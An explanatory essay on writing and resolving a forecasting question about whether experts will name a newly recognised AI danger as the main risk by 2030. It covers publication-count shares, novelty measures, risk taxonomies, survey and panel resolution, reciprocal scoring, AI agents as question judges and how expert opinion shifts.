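A judge who compares paper counts from different years, for example to see whether a risk that was obscure in 2023 has since become prominent, should compare shares of all arXiv submissions rather than totals. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. A topic whose papers doubled in the last two years has therefore barely increased its share. arXiv's growth since the market opened doesn't affect the preprint rule, because all five counts are from the same day.

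The next problem is deciding what the share is a share of. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, arXiv's artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those two years while the other sections doubled. Those figures can't both be exact, since the total rose by 96%, but the AI section evidently grew much faster than the rest. (A report by Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for the whole of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.)

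A risk might have 30 papers in September 2024 and 60 in September 2026, about 0.15% of all submissions in both months. If the AI section grew from 1,000 papers to 6,000 between those months, the risk's share of that section would fall from 3% to 1%. The judge could report that interest doubled, stayed level or fell by two thirds, depending on the measure.

Conference papers are a steadier basis because reviewers have accepted them, though conferences have grown too. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures topics as shares of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. ICLR, one of the ten, accepted 1,573 papers in 2023 and 3,703 in 2025, so a topic with 50 papers there in 2023 would have needed 118 in 2025 to keep its share. Only 2.5% of all the papers come from ethics and society conferences. Even if all of those were about the same danger, it would look marginal in the combined figures,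 so a judge should also look at each type of conference separately.

arXiv has also changed what it accepts. Since 1 October 2026, each person has been able to submit only two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle authors who use AI tools. It hasn't reduced the total so far: Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. A paper counts only against whoever uploads it, so co-authors can take turns. Still, the cap could hold back a topic that depends on a few prolific authors more than one with hundreds of occasional contributors.

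Earlier changes may distort counts of new risks more. Gault reports that in late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science because so many were low-effort work by language models. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, arXiv still takes such papers once they have passed peer review, and ordinary research on the social effects of technology is unaffected. But people who think their colleagues have overlooked a danger often say so in a position paper, before anyone has data. Such an argument might have reached arXiv within days in 2023 but taken months in 2026. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established one, which could slow newcomers from other fields. Using shares instead of counts corrects for the total number of papers, but not for rules that hold back some kinds of paper more than others.

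### Comparing whole texts

A keyword search can fail because a field has changed its vocabulary. One alternative is to compare entire documents and find those that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) did this for more than nine million American patents in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*.

They first gave every word in a patent a weight, which is high if the patent uses the word often and earlier patents rarely did:

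weight = (the word's share of all words in the patent) × log(number of earlier patents ÷ (1 + number of earlier patents containing the word)).

If 999 of 1,000 earlier patents contain the word, the natural logarithm is zero and the word has no weight. If only nine contain it, the logarithm is about 4.6. Comparing the word weights of two patents then gives a similarity, ρ, that ranges from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).

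When comparing two patents, the researchers calculate the weights as of the earlier one's date. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". By 1990, when General Motors patented an alternating-current ignition system, tens of thousands of patents had used it. With weights from 1990, the phrase would hardly count, and Tesla's patent would appear to have had almost no influence. A judge comparing texts about AI would also need to use weights from the earlier text's date, because by 2030 the vocabulary of the leading risk will be common.

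A patent's backward similarity, BS, is the sum of its similarities to all patents from the previous five years. Its forward similarity, FS, is the same sum for the next five years. Its importance is FS ÷ BS. Here are three imaginary papers about AI risk, each with four earlier and four later papers for comparison:

| Paper | Similarity to earlier papers | BS | Similarity to later papers | FS | Importance |
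|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a new topic | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.50 | 6 |
| Joins a busy topic | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Strange and ignored | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 |

The strange paper and the conventional one get the same score, so a judge also needs to check BS separately. Growth in the number of papers also distorts the score, because FS is a sum. If twice as many papers appear in the later period and their average similarity stays the same, every score doubles. Kelly and colleagues handle this kind of problem by comparing each patent with others from the same year.

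Nobody can calculate FS until the later texts exist. A forecaster in 2026 can compute BS and find the papers that least resemble earlier work, but most of those will probably turn out like the strange paper in the table. Even the judge may have to use an incomplete measure, because a paper from the end of 2027 won't have five years of later texts until the end of 2032, two years after the market closes.

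To test their measure, Kelly and colleagues looked up about 250 historically important patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents, or 78% after adjusting for the year. But the patents for pasteurization and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth. The measure is informative about large groups of documents but not reliable enough to decide a bet about a single idea.

*Individuals, institutions, and innovation in the debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applied a related method to some 45,000 speeches from France's first revolutionary parliament. A computer model described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics. The researchers measured how surprising one speech's mixture would be to someone who expected another's. If topic i has a share of pᵢ in a speech and qᵢ in the comparison speech, the surprise is the sum of pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) over all topics.

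A speech's novelty is its average surprise compared with a fixed number of speeches before it. Its transience is its average surprise compared with the same number of speeches after it, so low transience means that later speakers kept to the new pattern. Resonance is novelty minus transience.

In a field with only two topics, earlier papers might devote 75% of their text to misinformation and 25% to loss of control. A new paper that reverses these proportions has a novelty of 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.75) + 0.75 × log₂(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.79. If later papers have the same mixture as the new paper, its transience is 0 and its resonance is 0.79. If they return to the old mixture, its transience is 0.79 and its resonance is 0. If they split their text evenly between the two topics, its transience is about 0.19 and its resonance is about 0.60.

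In the French parliament, the patterns in novel speeches persisted more than the researchers expected. The radical Robespierre scored high on both novelty and resonance, while the conservative Abbé Maury mostly kept to existing patterns, which persisted after he spoke. But Barron and colleagues stress that they tracked patterns of speech rather than agreement. Other deputies might take up a speaker's subject to reject his position. Similarly, the first paper to propose some danger of AI would score high on resonance if a hundred later papers argued that the danger was imaginary.

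Both methods compare vocabulary, which is a poor guide to whether a danger is different in substance. A paper about AI systems secretly loyal to a politician might share most of its words with older technical papers on hidden behaviour in machine-learning models, so it would look familiar. Conversely, an old danger would look new if a paper described it in new jargon.

### Checking the risk against a list of categories

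A judge could instead check whether the leading risk of 2030 fits an existing classification of AI risks. The obvious choice is the AI Risk Repository, the collection on which the MIT Delphi study based its list. Slattery and colleagues built its classification by trying to sort every risk they had collected into the six broad areas of a 2022 classification of language model risks. When some didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again, until they had seven domains and 24 subdomains.

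The risks that most often failed to fit the 2022 version concerned safety failures in AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance among developers. None of these was new in 2022. Misalignment, for example, had worried people for years but fell outside a scheme designed for language models. A risk can therefore fail to fit a list just because the list is narrow. The 74 frameworks in the repository cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average, so a judge who relied on a typical one would call the other 16 new.

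The final categories have the opposite problem, because Slattery and colleagues revised them until every properly described risk fitted. The share that fitted nowhere was therefore almost bound to be zero. The researchers filed 1,506 of their 1,725 risks, or 87%, under these categories. The other 219 either lacked the necessary detail or weren't risks by the project's definition. One framework, for instance, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

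Later additions are a better test, since the categories already existed when they arrived. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history:

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

The rounded numbers of risks add up to more than 1,725, so they are only a rough guide. The first version had 23 subdomains. The team has since added 31 frameworks and roughly 950 risks, but only one new subdomain, for risks from interactions among many AI agents. This may be because new kinds of danger are rare, or because the subdomains are broad enough to cover almost anything.

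A judge should sort frameworks by when they came out rather than when they entered the repository, because an update can include older work. The December 2025 update, for example, includes a British government paper from 2023. Even the repository's first version appeared after the Manifold question opened.

The repository also leaves out documents about a single category of risk, along with commentaries, theses and anything not in English. *Gradual Disempowerment* wouldn't qualify as a source because it is about one danger. An idea can enter only after somebody includes it in a broader framework, which may take years.

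Slattery and colleagues also classify risks by cause. They record whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after the system's release. Each of the three questions also has an "other" option, which makes 27 possible combinations. Every risk fits one of them, so this classification can show at most that a risk has an unusual combination of causes, not that it is new.

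Counting how many frameworks include a category is more useful than checking whether any do. More than three quarters of the 74 frameworks cover failures of AI systems in some form, about 7% cover risks from many interacting agents, and only two cover AI welfare. Checking only whether each category exists would make all three seem equally well known. Judged by its share of frameworks, AI welfare was close to unknown among people who compile such lists, although newspapers had covered the idea widely.

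Someone still has to decide where a new risk belongs. In the repository, one reviewer classified each risk, consulting the team when necessary, and put risks that fitted several categories into the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether outsiders could reliably classify novel risks with their system, which is what a judge in 2030 would have to do. They also expect new risks to emerge where their domains meet, such as when language models control robots. Their system has no rule for deciding whether a combination of two existing categories counts as a new one.

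### A harm that the scale left out

A risk can have its own category and still go unmeasured, as AI welfare did in the Delphi study. None of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covers suffering in an AI system, so the organisers told experts to adapt the one for human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the AI welfare results out of their main charts. Harm to animals wasn't directly on the scale either, and it had no category, so nobody could have noticed the omission from an odd set of ratings.

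## Writing rules that two judges would apply alike

Two honest people may apply the same test for newness differently. How often they disagree depends partly on who decides. That could be the author, a panel of judges, the organisers of a named survey, experts who vote later, or a language model applying written rules.

### The author or a panel of judges

A question's author knows what it was meant to find out. When mariopasquato told a trader that a few obscure forum posts wouldn't disqualify a risk, he was explaining an intention that only he could have known. An author can also deal with unforeseen cases without extra work. But when the author judges the outcome, traders have to forecast one person's opinion as well as events, and that person may lose interest or die before 2030.

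For the Manifold question about 2100, the author plans to poll "experts", a group that includes philosophers, superforecasters and superintelligences. When a trader asked what should happen if the author is dead by then, the author replied that whoever is in charge should run the poll as closely as possible to the way the author would have. That successor would have to guess whom the author would have counted as an expert.

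A panel's verdict depends less on any one person's judgment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Five specialists decide what counts as substantial help by voting on whether the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. They may still interpret "important" differently, but they all vote on the same written criteria.

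Extra judges help if they make different mistakes. If each has an 80% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But if all five misread an ambiguous rule in the same way, their majority verdict is no more accurate than a single judge's.

The best-qualified judges may also have a stake in the outcome. Rogers (2022), in *A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power*, notes that the only people able to judge a technical prediction often belong to a small group of specialists with their own biases. Scientists may refuse to take part in forecasting competitions because their competitors would be judging them. Likewise, a researcher who has built a career on an AI risk has an interest in whether a panel calls it new.

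### Surveys that change or disappear

Resolving a question by a published survey leaves little of the decision to anyone with a stake in it, and the rule can be as short as "yes if the figure is above 50%". However, whoever writes the question usually does not control the survey.

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed how 421 people had forecast developments in AI during 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, the ability of its models to change people's minds, from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%. Three similar questions, about cybersecurity, autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, resolved to yes. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so the organisers voided that question. The forecasts could not be scored, even though models could still persuade people. The question needed a fallback, such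 as three named experts who would apply the company's last published definition.

A question can also be settled with an incomplete source instead of being voided. For another question in the same survey, about scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks, the organisers used a score that covered only five of them. This was probably close enough for a forecast of technical progress, but it would be harder to defend using a survey that left out an option that might have won.

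A survey can also go ahead as planned and still leave the answer unclear. The Manifold question *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is whether the median answer will be above 5% in the "next" AI Impacts survey. Its author knew of the 2016 and 2022 rounds and guessed the next might come in 2028. But AI Impacts ran one in 2023 and another in 2024, and has apparently not published the second. "Next" could mean the first survey after 2022, the first after the market opened, or the next one published.

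If the question means the 2023 survey, the median was exactly 5%. A trader whose account is marked as a bot argued that this isn't above 5%, so the answer should be no. That is the natural reading of the title's ">5%", but the description doesn't cover ties. Ties are likely because people who think a risk is small but real often write 5%. The median was also 5% in 2022. Naming the survey year and stating that exactly 5% means no would have avoided both problems.

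### Letting a panel vote later

In forecasting, intersubjective resolution means settling a question by what a named group of people says at a later date. LEAP, the expert panel discussed earlier, uses it for questions that have no objective answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

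The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The advantage of this method is that nobody has to design a test in 2026 that will still make sense decades later. The future panel can look at the systems that exist then and decide whether they fit the definition. The panel could be wrong, and readers easily forget that the forecast was about the panel's opinion. In its heading for these results, the institute gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI without mentioning the vote or the condition. Multiplying 80% by one half gives only about a 40% chance of a majority by 2050, though multiplying medians is imprecise.

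A footnote in the post gives a second definition of AGI, as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best one could meet the first definition but not the second. If the panelists of 2040 receive a different definition from the one forecasters saw in 2026, they will be voting on a different question.

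The panel may change too. For a question about the speed of AI progress, the institute plans to ask LEAP's members in December 2030 whether a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario best matches what has happened. But when it launched the panel, it planned to run surveys only through 2028, according to a summary posted under *Introducing LEAP*. Under the rule, if the panel no longer exists or its membership has changed significantly, the institute will recruit another with 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists. A new panel with the same mix of professions could still hold different views.

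Panelists who forecast a vote could later vote to make their forecasts come true. In a panel of 339 experts, one person can move the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, so this matters only if many panelists do it or the vote is very close.

### Three numbers that LEAP's report confused

In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues misreported the answers to the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, but the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and another member, titotal, explained it in detail.

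The report had mixed up three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of panelists who will choose it. Someone certain that progress will be rapid and that 60% of the panel will say so would answer 100%, 100% and 60%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* made the same point about elections. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

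In titotal's example, an expert gives a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid". If it isn't, she still gives this a 20% chance, because she thinks the panel leans slightly towards seeing rapid progress. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361, or about 36%.

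A reader who mistook this figure for her view of AI progress would overstate that view by 13 points. Even if she thought the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong in each direction, the figure would be 28% rather than 23%.

The share of panelists who say "rapid" is a different quantity. Suppose she expects 49 of 57 panelists to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 13 if it isn't. The average, weighted by her probabilities, is about 21 panelists, or 37% (titotal gives 20, or 35%). This average is her best answer if the organisers square each forecaster's error, as they do for this question. If they used the size of the error without squaring it, her best answer would be the more likely outcome, 13 panelists or 23%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

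Many panelists probably answered the wrong question. The text is three and a half pages long, most of it scenarios, and it doesn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread it. The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the average predicted share of panelists, but the correction can't show what the panelists had in mind when they answered.

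The institute defended the design by saying that it wants to measure its experts' accuracy, and that a question about progress itself might have no agreed answer because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. He also argued that the mistake did not much affect the report, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings.

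These are reasonable points, especially the first. But titotal replied that a single question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will say "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panelists will answer at random. titotal would ask experts how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and what share of the panel will choose it if progress is rapid. The institute could score the second answer in 2030, and the third if progress turns out to be rapid. The first would record what experts believe.

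The question about 2030 has the same three parts: whether an unfamiliar danger is the greatest one, whether a majority of researchers will say it is, and what share of them will name it. A forecaster who expects about 30% of researchers to name a new danger should therefore put the chance that a majority will do so well below 30%.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasters who must wait until 2030 for a result have little reason to work hard now. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) proposes testing how well they predict one another's judgments on topics that nobody can score objectively. Its main example is reciprocal scoring, which *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pay each person more the closer she comes to the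 other team's median forecast. The hope is that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, both will settle on the most accurate answer (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*).

Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could write zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious work. If they win a prize only when all three give the same answer, they could settle on any of these figures, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if they all know that one of them always does the serious work, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same figure, the other two can win only by doing the work as well.

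In June 2021 the researchers tested the idea on 1,284 people, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. One group could win $100 prizes for coming closest to the truth, a second for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third in a random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better, and the third was less accurate, at −0.34. On another measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought likely, the first group did slightly better than the second (−0.61 against −0.51).

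These results are encouraging, but Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters, not people like themselves. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be right and tried to be right too. Two evenly matched teams would have less reason to do this when predicting each other. In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government didn't adopt, so the similarity might mean that both teams were right or only that they shared assumptions.

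The main worry is that people will guess what the crowd thinks. Lehmann gives the example of a game that rewards two players if they label a picture with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which kind it is. Using a team's median reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each has only a 1% chance, the whole team misses it about 60% of the time. Evidence for a danger that hardly anyone has noticed is likely to be that hard to find, so reciprocal scoring could discourage people from reporting the very dangers the question is about.

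Using reciprocal scoring to pay the researchers who vote in 2030 would be a serious mistake. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related scheme in which people who earned more for matching others quickly learned to coordinate on false reports, while people who received a flat fee were more honest. The voters should therefore get a flat fee or nothing, and reciprocal scoring is better kept for people who forecast the vote.

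### Language models as judges

Language models can settle thousands of questions cheaply, with no risk that a judge loses interest. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and settle them in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question. If they disagreed, a fourth, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie.

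An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand, which took about 13 minutes each. The agents had got four wrong. They gave the wrong answer to two, and answered two others that they should have annulled because the necessary data didn't exist. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The system's failure to annul questions is a bad sign for a question like the one about 2030. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of their questions, or almost 60 of the 1,499, needed annulling, but the system annulled only five, all through the tiebreaker. The Gemini agents tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source. If no adequate survey exists in 2030, agents like these might answer confidently from a news story about researchers' fears instead of annulling the question.

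The questions were also unusually clear. The system started with about 14,000 and discarded nearly nine in ten, including any that another agent rated less than "great" for clarity. Most of the remaining questions were about subjects like regulation, court cases and financial markets, where an official source often settles the answer. The researchers estimated that the questions it kept had to be annulled about half as often as those on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions. Even so, the three Gemini agents failed to agree 131 times. The two agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, and each disagreed with the third, whose instructions were worded differently, about 100 times.

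The models are now about a year old, and newer ones may well make fewer errors. A model could already be trusted to check whether a published figure is above 50%. But even a better model can't determine whether a danger is "completely different" if nobody has defined the phrase. It would also be awkward for a model to rule on the dangers of its own maker's products. Models would be more useful before the question opens, when an author could have several of them apply a draft rule to hundreds of invented cases and then rewrite any wording they apply differently.

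### The 2030 question, rewritten

A precise version might ask: "Will most AI researchers surveyed in 2030 name as the main risk of AI a danger that was not already known at the end of 2023?" These rules would settle it:

1. The baseline date is 31 December 2023.
2. The organisers email 10,000 people chosen at random from the human authors of papers at the 2029 editions of five conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which cover machine learning, and FAccT and AIES, which cover ethics and society.
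3. In June 2030 these people answer an open question: "What do you consider the main risk of AI? Describe what would cause the harm and who would suffer it." Two people sort the answers separately and then settle their differences. If at least 2% of respondents describe the same danger and it isn't on the baseline list, it goes on the ballot.
4. In October 2030 the same 10,000 people receive the ballot, in random order: "Which one of these do you expect to do the most harm by 2060, taking into account both how likely it is and how bad it would be?" They can also choose "something else" or "none of these is a serious risk". They then say whether their choice deserves no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern. The survey is valid if at least 1,000 people complete the ballot.
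5. The answer is yes if more than 50% of those people choose the same new danger, and at least half of those who choose it say that it deserves substantial or extreme concern. Exactly 50% on the ballot means no.
6. Two judges with no career or money at stake decide separately whether the danger is new. It must fit none of the definitions on the baseline list, and most of the harm must remain even if people prevented everything on that list. A search must also find fewer than 30 papers, preprints or forum essays from before the baseline date that describe both its cause and its harm. If the judges disagree, a third decides.
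7. If the organisers haven't published a valid survey by 31 March 2031, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answers both questions by 30 June. If that panel no longer exists, a new one with at least 100 members and the same mix of professions takes its place. If neither panel votes by then, the author cancels the question.

The baseline list is as follows:

| Known danger | Definition |
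|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend, and people can't correct it in time |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | A person, group or state uses AI to make or use weapons, including viruses, or to break into computers |
| Failures in critical services | AI that helps to run something like a hospital or power grid makes a serious error, or attackers take control of it |
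| False information and manipulation | AI spreads falsehoods, or people use it to deceive others or sway their opinions |
| Concentration of power | A ruler, company or small group uses AI to gain or keep control over other people |
| Unemployment and inequality | AI takes people's jobs or greatly widens the gap between rich and poor |
| Human disempowerment | People gradually lose economic power or their say in decisions as AI takes over their roles |
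| Unfair treatment | AI systems discriminate against some groups or work worse for them |
| Loss of privacy | AI exposes personal information or helps someone to watch people without their consent |
| Dependence and isolation | People rely on AI too much, spend less time with one another or lose their sense of purpose |
| Reckless competition | Companies or states release unsafe AI because they fear falling behind |
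| Environmental harm | Building and running AI uses too much energy, water or raw material |
| Harm to AI systems | AI systems suffer, or people wrong them in some other way |

Most of these entries come from the market's four examples and the eleven scenarios in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. People were also discussing the others (privacy, competition, the environment and harm to AI systems) by then. The entry on human disempowerment settles a close case in advance by counting gradual disempowerment as known. An author who disagrees can delete the entry, but only before anyone bets.

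Only a majority for a single new danger produces a yes, so researchers can divide their votes among the thirteen known dangers without affecting the result. Splitting the votes for a new danger would matter, which is why the survey has two rounds. Murphy and colleagues planned something similar for LEAP. They asked panelists to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words, and the most common answers would become the options in a later question. They also offered $200 prizes for the best explanations, and told panelists that they were likely to win by proposing an important limitation that others rarely mentioned but would accept on reflection. A similar prize in the June round would reward people for reporting an overlooked danger, which reciprocal scoring might discourage.

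The limit of 30 texts is arbitrary, but it doesn't rise or fall with the number of papers about unemployment. Forum essays also count toward it, so three LessWrong posts wouldn't disqualify a danger, but three thousand probably would. Finding a host for the survey is the hardest part. LEAP is a natural candidate for the fallback because the Forecasting Research Institute already asks LEAP's members about catastrophic risks.

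### A trial with past cases

Before the question opens, the author should find out whether two people really do apply the novelty rule in the same way. The author could prepare 40 past cases, each with a danger, a date, a list of the dangers known by then and a file of earlier texts. One case might be damage to the ozone layer from spray cans, as of 1970. Most of the others should be obscure, so that the judges don't know which dangers later became famous. The judges then classify every case without talking to each other. Suppose they produce these results:

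| | Judge B: new | Judge B: known |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: new** | 8 | 5 |
| **Judge A: known** | 3 | 24 |

They agree on 32 of 40 cases, or 80%. But they would often have agreed by chance, because both call most cases known. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Judge A calls 13 cases new (32.5%) and Judge B calls 11 new (27.5%). By chance, both would say "new" in 0.325 × 0.275 = 8.9% of cases and both would say "known" in 0.675 × 0.725 = 48.9%, so chance agreement is 57.9%. Their actual agreement is 80%, which gives a kappa (κ) of (0.800 − 0.579) ÷ (1 − 0.579), or about 0.53. The judges are therefore only about halfway between chance agreement (κ = 0) and perfect agreement (κ = 1).

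The author should then rewrite the definitions that caused the eight disagreements and run the trial again with 40 fresh cases. Reusing the old ones would show only that the new wording fits cases the author has already seen. If the judges now agree on "new" for 10 cases and "known" for 27, and disagree on three, κ rises to about 0.82, which many researchers would call very good agreement. But with only 40 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1. Four times as many cases would halve the margin of error.

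The cases also need to include plenty of dangers that might be new. If each judge called one of the 40 cases new, and they picked different ones, they would agree 95% of the time but κ would be slightly below zero. Judges can also have a high κ and still be wrong, for example if both label every case that involves a disobedient machine "misalignment".

### What the precise version leaves out

Rogers gives an imaginary example of how making a question more precise can make it less useful. A climate scientist wants to know which of two models better predicts the number of large storms in the United States during the 2020s. After the two research groups negotiate, the question becomes whether Kansas will have at least 300 tornadoes in 2024. Anyone can check the answer, but it is much weaker evidence of which model is better.

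The rewritten question loses some of the original's meaning in the same way. If 45% of researchers rank the same new danger first in 2030, and no known danger gets more than 10%, the answer will be no despite a large change of opinion. It will also be no if 60% choose new dangers but split their votes among three of them, even though most researchers would then rank first a danger that hardly anybody discussed in 2023. The organisers should publish the combined share for all new dangers, even though it doesn't decide the question.

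An unexpected route to misalignment would count as known even if earlier researchers had badly misunderstood it. The survey also leaves out economists, lawyers and company engineers who don't publish at the five conferences, and they might be the first to recognise a danger that machine-learning researchers overlook. The ballot fixes one meaning of "main risk", so a researcher who thinks another danger needs work more urgently can't say so.

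## Forecasting how far expert priorities will move

Once the rules are fixed, a forecaster still has to estimate how many researchers will rank a given danger first in 2030. No narrowly defined danger has majority support today, so opinion would have to change a lot in about four years for any of them to win a majority. The likelihood of that depends on how the change would happen, since some kinds of change take a generation and others a few weeks.

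### How a field changes its mind

A field's average opinion can move because its members change their minds or because its membership changes. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 researchers (20%) think a certain danger is the main one. Over the next few years, another 1,000 people join, and 500 of them think the same. Now 700 of the 2,000 researchers (35%) hold that view, although nobody has changed their mind.

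By the same arithmetic, newcomers could give the view a majority even if nobody already in the field changed their mind. More than 80% of newcomers would have to hold it if the field doubled, but just over 60% would be enough if the field quadrupled. AI is growing fast enough for this to matter. ICLR, a leading conference, accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, though the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

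Only a panel survey, which asks the same people again, can separate experts changing their minds from new people joining the field. A repeated cross-section, which asks a fresh sample each time, would show a rise from 20% to 35% that looks like persuasion even if newcomers caused it. The distinction is useful to a forecaster because many of the researchers of 2030 are students now, and someone could survey their views today.

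People can also change their minds all at once because they watch one another. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who will each riot once enough others have started. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other rioter, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead, only the first person riots. A survey of attitudes would show almost no difference between the two crowds. Researchers could be just as hard to predict if they rank a risk first only after enough colleagues they respect have done so.

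### How rarely people change their minds

People often change their answer when asked a question again, but most of these changes don't last. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same American adults three times over four years. If people update their views, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, but if they have settled views and answer a little erratically, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well.

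One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 of the 257 would still have given the new answer in the third interview. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds permanently.

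Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 items. The share of people who changed lastingly was below 1% for most items and never above 5%. If AI researchers' views were as stable, changes of mind would barely affect a ranking by 2030.

The exceptions look more like AI, though. People changed their minds about gay rights, which politicians and the media were debating constantly. They also changed their confidence in the executive branch when a new president took office, because the same words now referred to different people. AI is also almost always in the news, and by 2030 the word will refer to systems very unlike those of 2023. Public attention doesn't explain every shift in opinion. Support for gay marriage and legal marijuana both rose in this period, but while many individuals changed their minds about marriage, support for marijuana grew mainly because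 younger people were replacing older ones.

Four years may also be too short to detect some lasting changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes do change after major life transitions.

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea by comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose star scientists had lived. After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the outsiders' additional papers had made up for the loss.

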